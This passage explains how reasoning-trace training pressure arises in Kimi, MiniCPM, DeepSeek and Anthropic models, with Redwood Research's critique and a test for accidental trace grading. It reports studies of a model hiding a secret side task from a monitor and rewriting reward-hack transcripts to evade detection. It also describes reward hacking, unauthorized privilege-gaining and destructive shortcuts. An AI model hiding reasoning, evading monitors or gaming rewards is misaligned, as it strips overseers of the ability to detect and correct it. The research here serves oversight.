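In *Kimi k1.5*'s objective, correctness depends only on the problem, the answer and the reference answer. It is less clear whether the mathematics grader also receives the reasoning trace. The paper lists the grader's inputs as the question, the reference answer and the "response", a term it uses elsewhere for the trace and answer together. If the grader does receive the trace, a persuasive derivation could help a wrong answer pass, and training could then reinforce persuasive traces.

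Another developer has since revised Kimi's length reward. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a model for live interaction through text, images and sound, and its length reward is

λ · min( 1, (longest − shortest) / τ )

Here λ is the number in Kimi's formula, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in a group to −0.5 for the longest, and τ is a threshold in tokens. As in Kimi's version, a wrong response can't get a positive length reward. The new factor shrinks the reward when the responses have similar lengths. If τ is 1,000, correct responses of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get +0.005 and −0.005 instead of +0.5 and −0.5.

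GRPO, which the MiniCPM team used, may undo this correction. If both responses are correct and differ only in length, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes their advantages +1 and −1 again. The correction would therefore work mainly in groups where some other reward also varies, unless the team used a version of GRPO without the division.

The MiniCPM team omitted the length reward for the first 480 steps so that training would converge faster, which fits the Kimi team's finding that an early length penalty can slow learning. The MiniCPM team also used a general reward model to improve answers and discourage unintended language mixing. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* does not specify whether this reward model reads the trace.

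### What changed in DeepSeek's later models

By December 2025, DeepSeek was training on far more agent tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 50,000 tasks for search agents, 25,000 for coding agents, 6,000 that require running code to solve a problem, and 4,400 in synthetic environments. Many have outcomes that a program can check. In one synthetic task, the agent plans a three-day trip under constraints on budgets, restaurant ratings and repeated visits, and its plan is easy to check even though one that meets every constraint is hard to find.

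For search, DeepSeek also included requests without a single right answer. A generative reward model, which is a language model that judges by writing text, scored the responses against rubrics. DeepSeek does not say whether those responses included the reasoning trace.

DeepSeek reports that the length reward in V3.2 held back the model's performance, which improved further without it. DeepSeek also reports that combining two measures kept the language consistent during reinforcement learning without using a reward. It excluded very unlikely tokens during sampling, then recorded which tokens it had excluded and excluded the same ones when computing the update, so that both steps used the same set of possible tokens.

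*DeepSeek-V4* describes three modes, one without a reasoning trace and two with increasing amounts of reasoning. DeepSeek trained each with its own length penalty and context limit. The mode with the most reasoning also adds an instruction to the prompt to "[e]xplicitly write out your entire deliberation process", including rejected hypotheses and alternatives. The instruction's stated purpose is thoroughness, but it might also make traces more useful to a monitor.

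For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself as a generative reward model that judges rollouts against rubrics, instead of a reward model like R1's that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to judge and to respond. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust, but a grader that shares the policy's parameters may also share its misconceptions.

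It is unclear whether this grader reads the reasoning trace. DeepSeek writes that it evaluates "policy trajectories", which in reinforcement learning usually means everything the policy generated. If that includes the trace, V4's rubrics reward the content of reasoning across a wide range of tasks, well beyond the scope of R1's safety reward. If it doesn't, V4's training may grade less of the reasoning than R1's did.

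DeepSeek also replaced the last, mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from specialist models, which minimizes

Σ wᵢ · KL(π, πᵢ), summed over the teachers

where π is the student, πᵢ is the *i*-th teacher and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. No reward appears in this formula, but the student also learns to match its teachers' traces. Suppose that at some point in a trace, the student mentions a shortcut half the time and the teacher only 5% of the time. The KL divergence for that choice is 0.83, and it reaches zero only when the student's rate also falls to 5%. If a reward taught the teacher to leave something out, the student can learn the same omission without any grader reading its traces. A full account of the pressure on V4's traces would therefore have to cover the rewards of more than ten teachers.

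The software that runs the training can also affect the length of traces. DeepSeek's computing cluster often interrupts jobs, and restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning would favour short ones. If every 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk of interruption, a rollout of 1,000 tokens finishes without interruption 99% of the time, but one of 30,000 tokens does so only 74% of the time. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving each token as the model generates it and resuming from the same place. A developer that overlooked the problem would in effect select for shorter traces without any sign of it in the reward function.

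### Policies on grading traces

The four companies below have published different aims for the trace, and each has rewards or accidents that put some pressure on it.

| Developer | Stated aim | Known pressure on traces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep policy compliance and user preferences out of o1's trace training | Accidental grading in later training |
| Anthropic | Do not train against monitors that read traces | Filters on fine-tuning data; accidental grading |
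| DeepSeek | Limit the helpfulness reward's interference with R1's reasoning | Rewards for safety, language and length |
| Moonshot, the developer of Kimi | Judge a trace by whether it leads to a correct answer | Rewards for length; optional penalties for repetition |

OpenAI's reason for not grading reasoning traces is that it wants to use them for monitoring. *Chain of thought monitoring* argues that people can't keep up by checking only a model's actions, because reviewing 10,000 or more lines of complex code by hand is impractical, if not impossible. DeepSeek's aim for R1 was narrower. It applied only to the helpfulness reward and did not rule out grading the trace for other purposes.

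### Anthropic's accidental trace grading

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited set of customers in April 2026. Anthropic writes that, with two exceptions, it does not train against monitors that read a model's traces or internal activations.

One exception was in supervised fine-tuning, where some of the training examples came from earlier models' transcripts and Anthropic screened them with filters that had access to the traces. The other was a technical error that exposed traces to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, the error also exposed traces to preference models. The same error affected Claude Opus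 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to do complex work without readable reasoning and to act on information without mentioning it. Both abilities would make the model harder to monitor.

The 8% figure includes every episode in which reward code had access to the trace, whether or not the trace changed the reward. The exposure did no harm if the code did not use the trace, but a preference model probably would use it. The effect may also extend beyond the three areas, because behaviors learned under trace grading can carry over to other tasks, as they did in the earlier experiments with Qwen3-4B.

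Anthropic also describes a pressure that may have been passed down from older models. It generally does not train models in ways that directly reward reasoning for looking a particular way. But early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning traces. Imitation could have preserved part of that habit after the incentive was gone, much as distillation could have in V4. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive that it is aware of, but does not estimate its strength.

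### What Anthropic concludes from Claude's traces

Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's trace gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. For Mythos Preview, it claims only that if the trace does not discuss a topic legibly, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about that topic, because it would have to do all of that reasoning in its internal computation.

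Anthropic tested part of this claim by replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. The paraphrase should have destroyed any code hidden in the original wording, so this is good evidence against encoded reasoning in mathematics. The test does not show that the trace mentions everything that influences the answer, because a paraphrase would not restore a consideration that the original left out.

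Anthropic believes the model also benefits slightly from meaningless filler text, such as "1 2 3" repeated in place of reasoning. The extra tokens give it more computation, but almost none of that computation can build on earlier steps the way written reasoning does.

In another test, SHADE-Arena, the model must carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as a modest but notable gain in control over what the trace contains. The result can't show whether the training error contributed, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and Mythos Preview is much more capable in general.

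Anthropic also uses a monitor to look for reward hacking during training, but does not use the monitor's verdicts in the reward. In a test on known hacks, a key component of this monitor detected about 90% of them often enough for each to count as a severe issue. The hacks it missed included a confidently stated wrong answer that a grader model accepted.

Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected, to make the hacks less noticeable. With one attempt per transcript, none fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic does not train against this monitor, so it regards the second test as unrealistically hard. The result suggests that a policy trained against the monitor could learn to evade it, since reinforcement learning would give the policy far more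 than 50 attempts.

The company took a similar precaution when early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as gaining unauthorized privileges and taking destructive shortcuts. It added environments that penalize this behaviour but give no reward for finishing the task, so the model can't get more reward by hiding its misbehaviour. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, this removes a conflict between what the model has to do and what it can openly write. In some versions of these environments, the transcript already contains the misbehaviour, and training teaches the model to admit it and avoid making things worse.

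Much about Claude's rewards remains unpublished. Anthropic removed some material from its discussion of the error to protect intellectual property. The section on training data and process in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model does not define any reward. It describes post-training only as substantial and aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

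### Redwood Research's criticism

Redwood Research argues that the error in Mythos Preview's training was part of a pattern. It lists three incidents in which Anthropic exposed traces to the training signal.

| Models | Exposure | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Extent not given | Apparently unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
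| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes | A separate technical error |

Redwood thinks Anthropic should have changed its development process after the smaller error in Opus 4.6. It worries mainly about future models, because safety evaluations can mislead a company if training has optimized against them without the company noticing, and such mistakes become more likely as AI systems take over more of the development work. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic reported the errors openly, that Anthropic's risk assessment does not rely much on traces, and that the incidents do not represent Anthropic's safety work as a whole.

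Redwood estimates that a few hours of work could have revealed the larger error when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It suggests inspecting the exact input to the reward function for 100 random samples. If 8% of samples contain a trace that shouldn't be there, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is about 1%. Redwood accepts that the smaller error would have been harder to find this way and suggests focusing some checks on influential parts of training, such as the end. The inspector also has to know that traces shouldn't appear, and Redwood thinks poor communication on this point may have been part of the problem.

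Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that rewards on Claude's output have put significant pressure on its traces, and he doesn't think these accidents are the main influence. Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its output, and sometimes does its thinking in the output, so rewards that shape the output probably shape the trace as well. This is close to the feedback spillover that Marks, Drori and colleagues measured in small models. Greenblatt also thinks it plausible that the examples used early in training show models doing some reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude learned this habit from them.

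Greenblatt guesses that such pressure mostly affects whether a model writes down reasoning it doesn't need to write down, not how much it can work out without writing. If he is right, Anthropic's narrower claim about complex reasoning could hold even though the traces often omit simpler considerations. No published experiment on Claude separates the effect of the accidents from the effects of output rewards and inherited transcripts.

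### Altering only the trace

Redwood also proposes an automated test for accidental trace grading. A developer takes a sample of finished rollouts, changes only the trace in each, and runs the reward function again. If the reward changes, it depends on the trace. For R1, the safety and language rewards should change, but not the helpfulness reward. For Kimi k1.5, the test would show whether the mathematics grader reads the trace.

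A grader model may give different scores to the same text, so the developer has to distinguish real changes from this random variation. If repeated scores for one rollout have a standard deviation of 0.1 and altering the traces shifts the average score by 0.02, the developer would need about 400 pairs of original and altered rollouts for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. An effect this small could still matter over a long training run, the concern Redwood raised about OpenAI's tests of its own accidental grading.

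The kind of alteration also matters, because a grader might give the same score after a change of wording but a lower score after an admission of cheating is added. Random edits would rarely add or remove such an admission, so a careful test would include edits that do. It would also have to cover every environment, since Anthropic's error affected only three areas.

Even a thorough version of this test detects only direct grading. A reward that passes it can still change the trace through feedback spillover. The test also can't detect habits learned from earlier models' transcripts, because that training uses no reward function. To find either effect, a developer would have to compare the traces of models trained with and without the suspected influence.
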